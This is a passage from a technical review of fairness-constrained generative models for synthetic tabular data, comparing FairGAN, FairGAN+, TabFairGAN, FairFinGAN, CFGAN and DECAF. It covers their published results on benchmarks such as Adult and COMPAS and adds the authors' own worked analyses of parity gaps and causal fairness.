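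The bank's table shows how badly the argument can fail. Suppose λ is so large that the generator must give men and women identical distributions, and that it chooses the one that minimises the first divergence. Solving this numerically gives the following table for every 100 synthetic men, and the same one for every 100 synthetic women. (This and the next two paragraphs are also our own analysis.)

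| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 40.2 | 20.7 |
| Part-time | 9.2 | 29.9 |

This table is almost the same as the one the second naive model produces by shuffling the sexes, so a classifier trained on it learns the same rule and still has a gap of 0.40 among real applicants.

A smaller λ doesn't help. In the worked example, the men's rate changes by −λh/w1 and the women's by λh/w0. Weighting these changes by the groups' shares gives −λh and λh, which cancel. The same holds for every combination of X and Y as long as the groups don't differ too much. The two groups become more alike, but the relationship between X and Y in the whole table stays the same, and a classifier that never receives S learns only from that relationship.

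In the Adult dataset, some values occur almost exclusively in one sex, so the approximation fails, but the conclusion still mostly holds. At the optimum, the factor by which FairGAN scales the frequency of a combination depends only on how common that combination is among men and among women. Almost no women are listed as husbands at either income level, so FairGAN scales high-earning and low-earning husbands by about the same factor. The share of husbands with high incomes therefore hardly changes, and a classifier can still learn that husbands earn more.

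The gap on real people most likely fell to 0.0461 because actual training does not reach the theoretical optimum. On the artificial table with a single numerical column, the naive models reproduced the two real peaks, but FairGAN gave each group something close to a single bell curve, and the two curves had similar averages. If it blurs Adult's columns in a similar way, it weakens the link between proxies and income that the classifier would otherwise learn. Xu and Zhang's measure of realism, the distance between the synthetic and real distributions of X and Y, is not detailed enough to confirm this. It was 0.0233 for FairGAN and 0.0231 for the plain GAN. The reduction in the classifier gap is therefore an experimental result on one dataset, with no theoretical guarantee that it will occur on another.

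A year later, the same group tested FairGAN on Adult again, this time with logistic regression. Xu and Zhang found that training on FairGAN's data left a gap of 0.0901 on real records (standard deviation 0.0220), about half the 0.1834 gap after training on real data. But the difference between the two groups' true-positive rates grew from 0.1017 to 0.1473, so among people who really had high incomes, women were at a greater disadvantage. Xu and Zhang conclude that fair data do not always lead to fair classification, and they call FairGAN's assumption "wrong" for notions such as equalized odds.

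In *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues found the same problem in TabFairGAN, which uses a penalty instead of a second discriminator. Over most of the range of fairness weights, the synthetic data had a small parity gap, but classifiers trained on them still had a large one on real data. The exceptions were very low weights, which left the synthetic data unfair, and very high weights, at which the generator collapsed and produced only the most frequent label.

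### FairGAN+

*FairGAN+* (2019) responds to this by adding a classifier to the system and making its predictions fair directly. It has five networks. The generator now receives the label as well as the protected attribute and produces only X. D1 and D2 have the same tasks as before. The classifier η learns to predict Y from X on both real and generated records, and a further discriminator, D3, guesses S from the classifier's predictions. The combined value function is

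V = V1(G, D1) + λ · V2(G, D2) + μ · V3(η, D3)

where μ sets how much the fairness of the predictions counts. A separate term rewards the classifier for predicting labels correctly, and the generator for producing records whose labels the classifier can predict.

If D3 cannot guess a person's sex from the prediction, the predictions satisfy statistical parity. To aim for equalized odds instead, the program also gives D3 the person's true label. D3 then looks for differences in the predictions for men and women with the same label, and the classifier learns to remove them. FairGAN cannot do this because equalized odds depends on a classifier's errors, and FairGAN does not include a classifier.

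Xu and Zhang tested both versions on Adult with λ = μ = 1 and logistic regression as the classifier. One baseline was ACGAN, an older GAN with a built-in classifier but no fairness terms. Another was adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier on real data against a network that guesses the protected attribute from its predictions. All the results are for real records:

| Classifier | Parity gap | Difference in true-positive rates | Difference in false-positive rates | Accuracy |
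|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 0.1834 | 0.1017 | 0.0746 | 0.8448 |
| ACGAN | 0.1119 | 0.0854 | 0.0395 | 0.8359 |
| Trained on FairGAN's data | 0.0901 | 0.1473 | 0.0361 | 0.8256 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.0760 | 0.0388 | 0.0184 | 0.7902 |
| FairGAN+, for parity | 0.0141 | – | – | 0.8178 |
| FairGAN+, for equalized odds | – | 0.0312 | 0.0245 | 0.8218 |

The parity version of FairGAN+ had by far the smallest parity gap, with a standard deviation of only 0.0065. Its accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of the classifier trained on FairGAN's data. The equalized odds version was about as fair as adversarial debiasing and three percentage points more accurate. Xu and Zhang attribute these results to training the generator and classifier jointly. They may be right, but they do not say how they tuned adversarial debiasing, and they did not test FairGAN+ without the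 generator.

The ACGAN row helps separate the effects of the components. In this experiment, both ACGAN and FairGAN+ draw each synthetic person's label and sex independently, which is enough to bring the data gap close to zero (0.0120 for ACGAN and 0.0106 for the parity version of FairGAN+). D2 makes X less informative about sex. The balanced error rate for guessing sex was 0.1964 on ACGAN's data and 0.3867 on FairGAN+'s. Yet ACGAN's classifier, with no fairness term, had a gap of only 0.1119, not much above the 0.0901 for FairGAN's data. The change in X therefore seems to have contributed little to fairness on real people, and most of FairGAN+'s improvement probably comes from D3.

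FairGAN+ produces a synthetic table and a classifier, but D3 constrains only the classifier. The paper does not test what happens when someone else trains a new classifier on the table, which is the usual reason for releasing one. The table was about as fair as FairGAN's by the balanced error rate, so there is no particular reason to expect a better result than from training on FairGAN's table.

### Later modifications

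Training a FairGAN for every new dataset takes data and computing power that some users lack. Nobile, Santin and colleagues (2022), in *Reprogramming FairGANs with Variational Auto-Encoders*, tried to reuse a trained model. They start with a classifier and a decoder trained on one table and keep both fixed. For a new table with different columns, they train only an encoder, which translates each new record into a short list of numbers that the decoder can turn into a record with the first table's columns. One discriminator checks that the columns shared by both tables look realistic, and another guesses the protected attribute from the translated record, as D2 does.

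They tested this on COMPAS and on a table of job candidates, in four settings that kept or changed the dataset and the prediction task. Without constraints, the translation worked well, reaching accuracies of 74.5% to 79.1%, compared with 78.8% for direct training. With the realism constraint, accuracy depended on how much weight they gave to classification. At a low weight, the translated columns passed the realism check in all four settings, but accuracy fell to 52.7% when both the dataset and the task changed, compared with 71.7% for direct training. A high weight raised that accuracy to 64.8%, but the translated columns then failed the check in both settings that kept the original dataset.

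The fairness constraint worked in only two of the four settings, those where the dataset changed. In these, the second discriminator's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended. No combination of weights achieved this when the dataset stayed the same, which should have been easier. Nobile and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and have no explanation for this failure. They also report no parity gaps, and three of their four classifiers predict gender or ethnicity rather than a decision about a person. The experiments therefore show that a FairGAN can be partly transferred to a new table, but not that the result makes decisions fairer.

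A more recent design adds the guessing network to a WGAN-GP and uses no labels. *Fair and Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data Generation via Clustering-based Variational Autoencoder* (Adouani and Chelly Dagdia, 2025) first compresses the real records with an autoencoder, adding noise for differential privacy, and sorts the compressed records into clusters. A WGAN-GP then generates new records for each cluster. A "fairness critic" predicts attributes such as gender or age from the generated records, and training adjusts the generator to make these predictions less accurate.

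Without a label, Adouani and Chelly Dagdia cannot measure a parity gap, so they calculate the mutual information between a record's cluster and the person's gender, which is zero if the cluster gives no information about gender. Adding the fairness critic lowered the mutual information on all six of their health and workplace datasets, for example from 0.0739 to 0.0360 on a table of HIV patients. This is evidence that a guessing network can work with the Wasserstein loss. The corresponding figures for age are unreliable, because for four of the five datasets with an age column, the value without the critic is identical to an unrelated cluster-quality score, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also trained no classifiers to make decisions about people, so their results don't show whether such decisions would be fairer.

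Other researchers have dropped the second discriminator. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) presents PF-WGAN, a WGAN-GP with one generator and one discriminator, and adds a parity term and a privacy term to the generator's loss. The paper gives simplicity as the reason. A parity term like this measures the gap in generated labels between groups directly, so it doesn't need a second discriminator.

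## TabFairGAN and FairFinGAN: a fairness penalty in the generator's loss

TabFairGAN (2021) is a WGAN-GP that replaces FairGAN's second discriminator with a penalty in the generator's loss. It first trains for accuracy alone, then adds the parity gap of each generated batch to the loss. On four datasets this almost eliminated the average parity gap in the synthetic data, but classifiers trained on that data were still noticeably unfair to real people. The penalty is also flawed because it rewards the generator for reversing the gap as well as for closing it. FairFinGAN (2026) penalizes the gap's absolute value, which should prevent this, but one of its synthetic tables still had a large reversed gap.

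### Two phases of training

In the first phase, the generator's loss is the usual −E[D(G(z))] . In the second phase, Rajabi and Garibay change it to

V_G = −E[D(x̂, ŷ, ŝ)] + λ_f · (P(ŷ=1 | ŝ=1) − P(ŷ=1 | ŝ=0))

where x̂, ŷ and ŝ are the generated columns, label and protected attribute. Unlike FairGAN, TabFairGAN generates the protected attribute itself. Each round of the second phase goes as follows:

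1. Update the critic four times with the ordinary WGAN-GP loss, using batches of 256 records and λ_p = 10.
2. Generate a new batch of 256 records.
3. Compute the critic's average score for the batch and the favourable rate in each group.
4. Adjust the generator's weights once to lower V_G.

The critic has no fairness term and keeps comparing generated records with the biased real ones. Its gradient therefore works against the penalty.

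Suppose a batch based on Adult has 172 men, 54 of them with high incomes, and 84 women, 10 of them with high incomes. The favourable rates are 0.314 and 0.119, so the gap is 0.195, and with λ_f = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.097 to the loss. The printed algorithm computes the rates by counting records, but whole-number counts have no useful gradient. The program presumably adds up the Gumbel-softmax outputs instead, since these are close to 0 or 1 but vary continuously.

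Rajabi and Garibay used different settings for each dataset:

| Dataset | Epochs for accuracy | Epochs with the penalty | λ_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 170 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Bank | 195 | 5 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 40 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Law School | 180 | 20 | 2.5 |

They don't explain how they chose these values, which matters because λ_f varies fivefold and the length of the second phase sixfold. In a separate experiment they raised λ_f from 0.05 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05, training five models at each value for 170 epochs without the penalty and 30 with it. The data gap fell significantly as λ_f rose, while the loss of accuracy grew slightly. (The text says the gap fell as λ_f "decreases", which must be a slip.)

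Rajabi and Garibay argue that TabFairGAN is more stable than FairGAN because it uses the Wasserstein loss and has one critic instead of two discriminators. This is plausible, but they did not run FairGAN for comparison.

### Equal labels and unequal predictions

FairGAN's second discriminator learns to predict the protected attribute from X and Y together. TabFairGAN's penalty depends only on the label and the protected attribute, so the other columns can differ between the groups as much as they would without the penalty.

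In the bank's table, the officers approved 62 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so a generator can close the gap by approving 26 more women. If it picks them at random from the 64 women the officers refused, the approval rates become 76% for full-time women and 52.5% for part-time women, while the rates for men stay at 70% and 30%. A classifier trained on the generated data can learn these differences.

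The data gap is now zero, but a classifier trained on this table can still be biased in either direction. In the table, 72% of all full-time applicants and 47% of all part-time applicants are approved, so the most accurate rule for a classifier that doesn't receive the sex column is still to approve full-time applicants and refuse the rest. That rule has a gap of 0.40 among the real applicants. A classifier that does receive the sex column learns to approve every woman and only the full-time men, which gives a gap of −0.20, in favour of women.

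Rajabi and Garibay define the classifier's input as X and S, so theirs probably received the protected attribute.

### Feldman's repair method

Rajabi and Garibay compared TabFairGAN with an older method that edits the real table instead of generating a new one. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues introduced that method in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They start from the "80% rule" used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process is suspect if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other group's. They prove that a classifier can break this rule only if its input reveals something about the protected attribute, so they edit the input to remove that information.

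The method repairs one numerical column at a time and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. The new value at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank. In an invented example from the paper, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups a distribution halfway between the two, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625.

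A full repair may remove information that a classifier needs, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one:

new value = (1 − λ) · old value + λ · fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5.

After a full repair, a single column gives no information about the group, but several columns together still might, because the method does not equalise the correlations between them. The method also needs columns whose values have an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories, such as occupation and marital status in Adult, from their experiments.

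The repair does not change the label or the protected attribute, so it cannot change the data gap. A fair comparison with TabFairGAN therefore uses the classifier gap instead.

### Results on four datasets

The four datasets are Adult, COMPAS, Bank and Law School. The protected attribute is sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. Bank describes 45,211 people whom a Portuguese bank contacted in a marketing campaign, and its label is whether they opened a term deposit. The advantaged group is people aged 25 or under, who opened one more often. Law School covers 19,567 Black and white American law students, and its label is whether they had high first-year grades.

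Rajabi and Garibay trained each model five times and tested a decision tree on real records. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the gaps:

| Dataset | Training data | Data gap | Classifier gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Real | 0.195 | – | 0.816 | 0.619 |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 0.082 ± 0.038 | 0.773 | 0.536 |
| | Repaired | 0.165 ± 0.048 | 0.121 ± 0.024 | 0.793 | 0.558 |
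| Bank | Real | 0.126 | – | 0.879 | 0.491 |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.060 ± 0.056 | 0.854 | 0.373 |
| | Repaired | 0.122 ± 0.004 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.776 | 0.384 |
| COMPAS | Real | 0.258 | – | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 0.208 ± 0.072 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| | Repaired | 0.119 ± 0.128 | 0.205 ± 0.055 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| Law School | Real | 0.302 | – | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.153 ± 0.072 | 0.847 | 0.916 |
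| | Repaired | 0.233 ± 0.103 | 0.289 ± 0.057 | 0.892 | 0.941 |

TabFairGAN's average data gap was close to zero on every dataset, partly because positive and negative gaps cancel out. On COMPAS, the standard deviation was 0.102, which means that an individual table typically had a gap of about 0.08 in one direction or the other.

The repair changes neither the label nor the group, so the data gaps in the repaired tables should have equalled the real gaps. On COMPAS, however, the average gap was less than half the real one and varied widely between runs. This discrepancy casts some doubt on how Rajabi and Garibay implemented the baseline, and they do not explain it. They say in the 2022 journal version that they chose the repair's λ to give the fairest results. It was 0.999 on three datasets and 0.9 on Bank, so the repair was nearly complete.

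TabFairGAN had a clearly smaller classifier gap than the repair only on Law School. Its gap was also smaller on Adult, 0.082 against 0.121, but with five runs each the difference could be chance. The two methods were about equal on Bank and COMPAS. The table has no classifier gap for a decision tree trained on real data, so it doesn't show directly how much either method reduced the gap. For Adult, Xu and Zhang's decision tree had a gap of 0.1547 on real data, which suggests that TabFairGAN removed roughly half of it.

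Accuracy fell considerably on Adult. Predicting a low income for everyone is about 76% accurate on the full table. The decision tree trained on real data beat this by five or six points, and the one trained on TabFairGAN's data by only one. On Bank, accuracy is almost useless as a measure because 7.55 people declined for every one who accepted, according to the dataset survey by Le Quy and colleagues. Always predicting a refusal is therefore 88.3% accurate, better than the decision tree trained on real data. TabFairGAN's eight-point accuracy lead over the repair thus means little, and their F1 scores are about equal.

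### The proxy column in COMPAS

COMPAS has the largest difference between the two gaps. The proxy that Rajabi and Garibay blame, the defendant's level of supervision, is in a column named RecSupervisionLevel and has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score that serves as the label. (The name suggests a recommended level, in which case the risk program may have derived it from the same assessment.)

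The generator has to change some labels or some defendants' race to close the data gap, but it can leave the link between supervision level and risk score mostly unchanged. The decision tree then learns this link, just as the bank's classifier learns to rely on working hours.

If the program treated the supervision column as an ordered number, the repair should have given both groups nearly the same distribution of values in it. The repair's classifier gap was still 0.205, so the column may not be the whole explanation. Rajabi and Garibay could have tested this simply by deleting the column and repeating the experiment, but they do not report doing so.

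### Why the penalty does not stop at zero

The penalty in V_G is the gap itself, including its sign. If the disadvantaged group overtakes the other, the gap becomes negative and the loss falls further. Only the critic can stop this, and there is a limit to how much a change of label can affect its score. (The analysis here and in the next part is our own, not a published result.)

Suppose the generator changes one woman's label from low to high income in the batch of 84 women and 172 men. The women's favourable rate rises by 1/84, so with λ_f = 0.5 the penalty falls by 0.5/84, or 0.0060. With one-hot encoding, the change moves her record by a distance of √2. An ideal critic is 1-Lipschitz, so her score falls by at most √2 and the batch average by at most √2/256, or 0.0055. This adds less to the loss than the drop in the penalty removes, so the total loss falls. Neither figure depends on the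 current gap, so the total loss falls whether the gap is 0.2, 0 or −0.3.

More generally, let the disadvantaged group make up a share w0 of the table. Changing the labels of a share δ of all rows, all in this group, adds at most √2 · δ to the Wasserstein distance and lowers the gap by δ/w0. Each unit of gap removed therefore costs at most

√2 · w0

If λ_f is larger than this, the generator can keep lowering its loss until everyone in the disadvantaged group has the favourable label. The gap is then P(Y=1|S=1) − 1.

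For a group that makes up 50% of the table, λ_f has to exceed 0.71. For a group of 5%, 0.07 is enough.

Other penalties behave differently. The following table assumes an ideal critic and a generator that can change only the labels of the disadvantaged group, starting from a real gap of g:

| Penalty | When the generator starts to reduce the gap | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| λ_f · gap | λ_f > √2 · w0 | Everyone in the group has Y=1 |
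| λ_f · absolute gap | λ_f > √2 · w0 | 0 |
| λ_f · gap² | λ_f > w0/(√2 · g) | w0/(√2 · λ_f) |

If the penalty is the absolute value of the gap, it rises again once the gap becomes negative, so the generator stops at zero. A squared penalty becomes weaker as the gap shrinks, so the generator stops before zero, much as it does with FairGAN's compromise.

*FairRR* (2024), a paper on another way of making training data fairer, describes TabFairGAN's penalty as the square of the parity gap, but both published versions of the TabFairGAN paper give the signed gap. The results also fit a squared penalty poorly. At λ_f = 0.5, with an ideal critic, a squared penalty would not reduce the gap between men and women on Adult at all, but Rajabi and Garibay reduced it to 0.009.

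### A test on race in Adult

In *FairFinGAN*, Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues (2026) ran TabFairGAN on Adult as a baseline for their own method. They used race as the protected attribute, which Rajabi and Garibay had not done on that dataset. The gap was 0.1040 in the real data and −0.7533 in TabFairGAN's synthetic table.

This is close to what the signed penalty predicts. According to the earlier survey, 6,319 of the 45,222 people in the cleaned Adult table are non-white, so w0 is 0.14 and the threshold for λ_f is 0.20. *FairFinGAN* reports using the baselines' published default settings. The published λ_f for Adult is 0.5, and the example in Rajabi and Garibay's code package uses the same value, so λ_f was almost certainly well above the threshold. Both methods one-hot encode categories, as the calculation assumes.

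To predict the gap, we also need the share of white people with high incomes. In the cleaned table, 24.8% of all people have high incomes, so a gap of 0.1040 implies a rate of 26.2% among white people. If every non-white person in the synthetic table had a high income, the gap would be 0.262 − 1, or about −0.74. As a rough check, *FairTest* (2015), a tool for detecting such disparities, found low incomes among 75% of white and 88% of Black people in Adult. That gives a white rate of 25% and a gap near −0.75. These figures also confirm that the 0.1040 gap compares white people with all non-white people, since the gap between white and Black people would be 0.13.

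The generator could instead change the race to white in the records of non-white people with low incomes. This also moves a record by √2, and changing all of these records would make the gap −0.77. The measured gap, −0.7533, lies between the two predictions.

However, the same calculation predicts poorly on other datasets. Women make up 32.5% of the cleaned Adult table, so the threshold for sex is 0.46, slightly below the λ_f of 0.5. The gap should therefore have reversed to about −0.69, but Rajabi and Garibay measured 0.009, and *FairFinGAN* reports 0.0273. With λ_f so close to the threshold, the outcome could depend on small details of training. This can't explain the results for COMPAS and Law School, because their weights of 2.2 and 2.5 exceed √2 and are therefore above the threshold for groups of any size. With an ideal critic, the generator would give every disadvantaged person the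 favourable label and everyone else the unfavourable one, for a gap of −1. The measured averages were 0.009 and 0.024.

Perhaps training on these datasets stopped long before the optimum, and Rajabi and Garibay picked the number of epochs that brought the gap close to zero. The second phase on Bank lasted only five epochs, which would be consistent with this. The program might also scale the penalty differently from the printed formula. The collapse that Eitan and colleagues found at very high fairness weights does not fit the theory either. The calculation shows that the printed loss doesn't stop the gap at zero, but we can't use it to predict how far a particular run will go. Anyone who uses TabFairGAN with a new protected attribute should check the sign of the gap, especially if one group is small.

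### FairFinGAN

FairFinGAN has nearly the same generator and critic as TabFairGAN and also trains in two phases, but its penalty applies to a classifier's predictions instead of the generated labels. Before the GAN trains, the classifier H learns to predict the label from real records. H is a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In the second phase, H predicts a label for each generated record, and the generator's loss includes the difference between the groups' predictions.

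The parity version minimises

−E[D(x̂, ŷ, ŝ)] + λ_f · |average of H for ŝ=0 − average of H for ŝ=1|

The equalized-odds version computes the same absolute difference separately among records with ŷ=1 and records with ŷ=0, and adds the two differences. It therefore penalises the generator if H treats men differently from women with the same generated label.

The generator can lower either penalty by changing the columns that H uses. For example, it could give more women the occupations and education that H associates with high incomes. In principle this addresses the weakness of TabFairGAN, which can close the data gap while leaving the proxies unchanged. But H was trained on biased real data and stays fixed, so lowering the penalty makes only H's predictions on the synthetic data fairer. A new classifier trained on the synthetic table may learn a different rule and will then apply it to real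 people, whose occupations and education have not changed.

Le Quy and colleagues trained both versions for 200 epochs, the last 50 with the penalty, and set λ_f to 0.5. They tested them on five financial datasets, some with two protected attributes. These are the data gaps, rounded to three decimals:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Real | CTGAN | TabFairGAN | FairFinGAN, parity | FairFinGAN, equalized odds |
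|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.199 | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
| Adult, race | 0.104 | 0.067 | −0.753 | −0.653 | 0.004 |
| Credit card, sex | 0.034 | −0.035 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Credit card, age | −0.056 | 0.049 | −0.097 | −0.008 | −0.168 |
| German credit, sex | 0.075 | 0.024 | −0.058 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Credit scoring, sex | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.060 | −0.051 | 0.002 |
| Credit scoring, age | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
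| Dutch census, sex | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.292 | 0.287 |

One of the two FairFinGAN versions came closest to zero in six of the eight rows, but it was not always the same version, so a user would not have known in advance which to choose. The parity version reduced the gap from 0.1989 to 0.1371 for sex in Adult, but only from 0.2985 to 0.2919 in the Dutch census, where the real gap was largest. CTGAN, which has no fairness term, did better there.

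Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. German credit has only 1,000 rows, 70% of them with good credit, so even a perfect generator's gap would vary by about 0.03 (one standard deviation) from sample to sample. The paper gives one value for each table and no spread across training runs. For sex in Adult, the equalized-odds version's gap matches the real one to four decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. In the credit card dataset, Y=1 means the customer defaulted, so a positive gap is not an advantage for the group coded as S=1.

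TabFairGAN's gap was further from zero than the real data's in five of the eight rows, though for sex in the credit card data the difference is too small to show in the table. TabFairGAN did much better in Rajabi and Garibay's own experiments, probably partly because they chose settings for each dataset, while *FairFinGAN* used defaults.

### Why the absolute value did not prevent a reversal

The parity version's gap of −0.6534 for race is surprising, because an absolute-value penalty should push a negative gap back towards zero. Part of the explanation is that the penalty is computed from H's predictions rather than the generated labels. According to the paper's text, H receives only X and S, so if the generator gives a non-white person a high income without changing anything else, H's prediction and the penalty stay the same. The average predictions for the two groups can therefore be equal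 even when their average labels are very different.

H may also be too insensitive to detect a difference. A similar neural network, trained on the table with the gap of −0.6534, had a parity gap of only −0.0723 in its predictions. If H's predictions differed by that amount, the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.0723, or 0.036, compared with 0.33 if it were calculated from the labels.

This explains the lack of protection but not the reversal. With no penalty on the labels, the critic should have kept them close to the real ones. Some reversal is possible as a side effect. If H gives non-white people lower predictions than white people with the same X, the generator has to give them better education or occupations than white people to make the averages equal, and the critic will then push the generator towards high incomes to match. But this seems unlikely to turn a gap of 0.10 into one of −0.65.

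The paper is also inconsistent about what H receives. Its algorithm passes the whole generated record to H, and H's input is wide enough to include the label. If H did receive the label, it could copy it, and the penalty would have strongly opposed the reversal. The program may therefore differ from the printed algorithm. Le Quy and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check.

The two generators have nearly the same design and both reversed the gap for race, so the reversals may share a cause unrelated to the sign of the penalty. This weakens the case for attributing TabFairGAN's −0.7533 to its signed penalty, despite the close numerical match. One could test this directly by training TabFairGAN on race several times with the signed gap and several times with its absolute value, keeping everything else the same. If the signed penalty is responsible, only the tables from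 the signed runs should have a large negative gap.

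## CFGAN and DECAF: removing causal links from the generator

CFGAN (2019) and DECAF (2021) are GANs whose generators follow a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which columns directly influence which others. The graph lets a user remove some of the routes by which the protected attribute affects the label and keep others. CFGAN does this during training, using a second discriminator, while DECAF cuts links in a generator that is already trained. In theory, a classifier trained on DECAF's synthetic data will also be fair to real people if the graph is correct. However, enforcing full parity can remove nearly all of a classifier's predictive power in practice.

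### Which part of a gap is unfair

FairGAN and TabFairGAN treat the whole parity gap as bias. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, object that part of a gap may have a legitimate explanation. Their example is a lender whose decisions depend on race in three ways:

- race → loan
- race → district → loan
- race → income → loan

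The first is direct discrimination. The second is redlining, in which a lender refuses people because of where they live. The third may be acceptable, since low income is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, even if one group earns less on average.

We can put invented numbers on this graph. (The calculations from them here and below are also our own.) Half of the applicants are white (S=1) and half are Black (S=0). High incomes go to 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black ones, and 80% and 20% respectively live in the north of the city. Within each group, income and district are unrelated. The lender approves the following shares:

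| Income | District | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | North | 85% | 65% |
| High | South | 55% | 35% |
| Low | North | 55% | 35% |
| Low | South | 25% | 5% |

Overall, the lender approves 67% of white and 23% of Black applicants, a parity gap of 0.44. Race itself accounts for 0.20 of this, district for 0.18 and income for 0.06. If income is a legitimate reason for the lender's decisions, the lender should remove the 0.38 due to race and district. To remove the remaining 0.06 while still rewarding high incomes, it would have to favour Black applicants over white ones with the same income.

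Causal definitions of fairness measure these parts separately. The **total effect** of S on Y is

P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(S=0))

where do(S=1) means setting S to 1 for everyone and letting the columns that depend on it change too. Zhang and colleagues show that this equals the parity gap if nothing in the graph influences S, as is usual for race or sex. **Direct discrimination** is the change in Black applicants' approval rate if the lender treated them as white but everything else stayed the same. **Indirect discrimination** is the change if race affected them as it affects white applicants only through columns with no legitimate role, such as district. **Counterfactual fairness**, as CFGAN defines it, requires a total effect of zero within each chosen subgroup.

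The parts add up here only because the example is additive, and sometimes data can't separate them. Suppose income also determined which district people could afford, and only routes through the district counted as unfair. Income would then lie on both a fair and an unfair route, and Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that the unfair part can't be estimated from observational data in such cases.

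### CFGAN's two generators

Depeng Xu, Wu and colleagues, including all four developers of FairGAN, introduced CFGAN in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). Its first generator, G1, has a small network for each column. Each network receives its own noise and the outputs of the networks for that column's parents, which are the columns with arrows pointing to it. In the lender example, the district network would receive race, and the loan network would receive race, district and income. A discriminator compares G1's records with real ones, as in an ordinary GAN.

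The second generator, G2, shares its weights and noise with G1, but S is fixed instead of generated. Setting S to 1 simulates a population in which everyone is white, and setting it to 0 simulates one in which everyone is Black. A second discriminator learns to predict from the labels which population they came from, and training adjusts the generators to make those predictions fail. Because the generators share weights, these adjustments also change the records from G1, which form the published table. A fairness weight λ balances the two goals.

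To remove indirect discrimination, the program lets S vary only along the unfair routes. In the lender's G2, the district network would receive 1 or 0 for race, while the income and loan networks would always receive 0. For counterfactual fairness, G2 uses only noise from which G1 generated someone in the chosen subgroup. Each criterion therefore needs its own training run.

### CFGAN on Adult

Depeng Xu and colleagues tested CFGAN on 11 columns of Adult, each reduced to two values to make the causal graph easier to discover. They report 65,123 rows, which equals Adult's 48,842 rows plus the 16,281 in its standard test split, so they may have included the test rows twice. They counted an effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as fair. For indirect discrimination, they treated every path through marital status as unfair.

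| Data | Total effect | Indirect discrimination | χ² distance from real data | Accuracy, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.1936 | 0.1754 | 0 | 0.8178 |
| CausalGAN | 0.1721 | 0.1508 | 14,482 | 0.8143 |
| FairGAN | 0.0021 | 0.0133 | 41,931 | 0.8088 |
| PSE-DR | – | 0.0243 | 12,468 | 0.8073 |
| CFGAN, total effect | 0.0102 | – | 14,566 | 0.8134 |
| CFGAN, indirect | – | 0.0030 | 19,724 | 0.8037 |

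CausalGAN, an earlier GAN, follows the causal graph but has no fairness term. PSE-DR, from the 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, modifies the graph and generates new data from it without a GAN.

The total-effect version of CFGAN produced fair labels, and its data was about as close to the real data as CausalGAN's. FairGAN's data was much further from the real data, probably because FairGAN is also trained to remove information about sex from all the other columns. For indirect discrimination, CFGAN had no clear advantage over PSE-DR, whose data was closer to the real data and still met the 0.05 threshold.

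To test counterfactual fairness, Depeng Xu and colleagues divided people into four subgroups by race and native country. The effects of sex on income ranged from 0.1266 to 0.2023 in the real data and from −0.0482 to 0.0209 in CFGAN's data. An alternative that predicts income only from columns that sex doesn't influence showed no effect in any subgroup, but its accuracy was 0.7615, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

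The paper measures effects in the synthetic data and does not report the classifier's gap on real people. This is a serious omission, because the total-effect version has the same weakness as TabFairGAN. The total-effect version could bring the lender's total effect to zero by adding a bonus of 24 points for Black applicants, without changing how district and income affect the decision. A classifier that doesn't receive race would then learn to approve everyone with a high income, and its gap among real applicants would be 0.20.

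Later papers with competing methods have also criticised CFGAN. In *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023), CFGAN removed the total effect in Adult and COMPAS, but its output was less similar to the original data than that of a method that reweights real records. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) points out that CFGAN has no theoretical guarantee of fairness, and argues that CFGAN is less stable because it trains two generators against two discriminators.

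### DECAF: one generator per column

DECAF also has a small generator for each column, but no second discriminator. The generator for column i computes

x̂_i = G_i(values of the column's parents, z_i)

where z_i is noise. The program generates columns in causal order, so that a column's parents always exist before the column itself. All the generators train together with a WGAN-GP loss against one critic, which receives complete records. This phase has no fairness term, so at the optimum the generators reproduce the biased distribution.

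A user removes a link after training by giving the receiving generator a substitute value for one parent, drawn at random from that parent's overall distribution. For the lender, one record might develop like this:

1. The race generator outputs "Black".
2. The income generator receives "Black" and noise, and outputs "high".
3. The district generator receives "Black" and noise, and outputs "south".
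4. The loan generator receives "Black", "high", "south" and a noise value of 0.45. It approves a loan when the noise is below the approval probability. The probability is 0.35, so it refuses.

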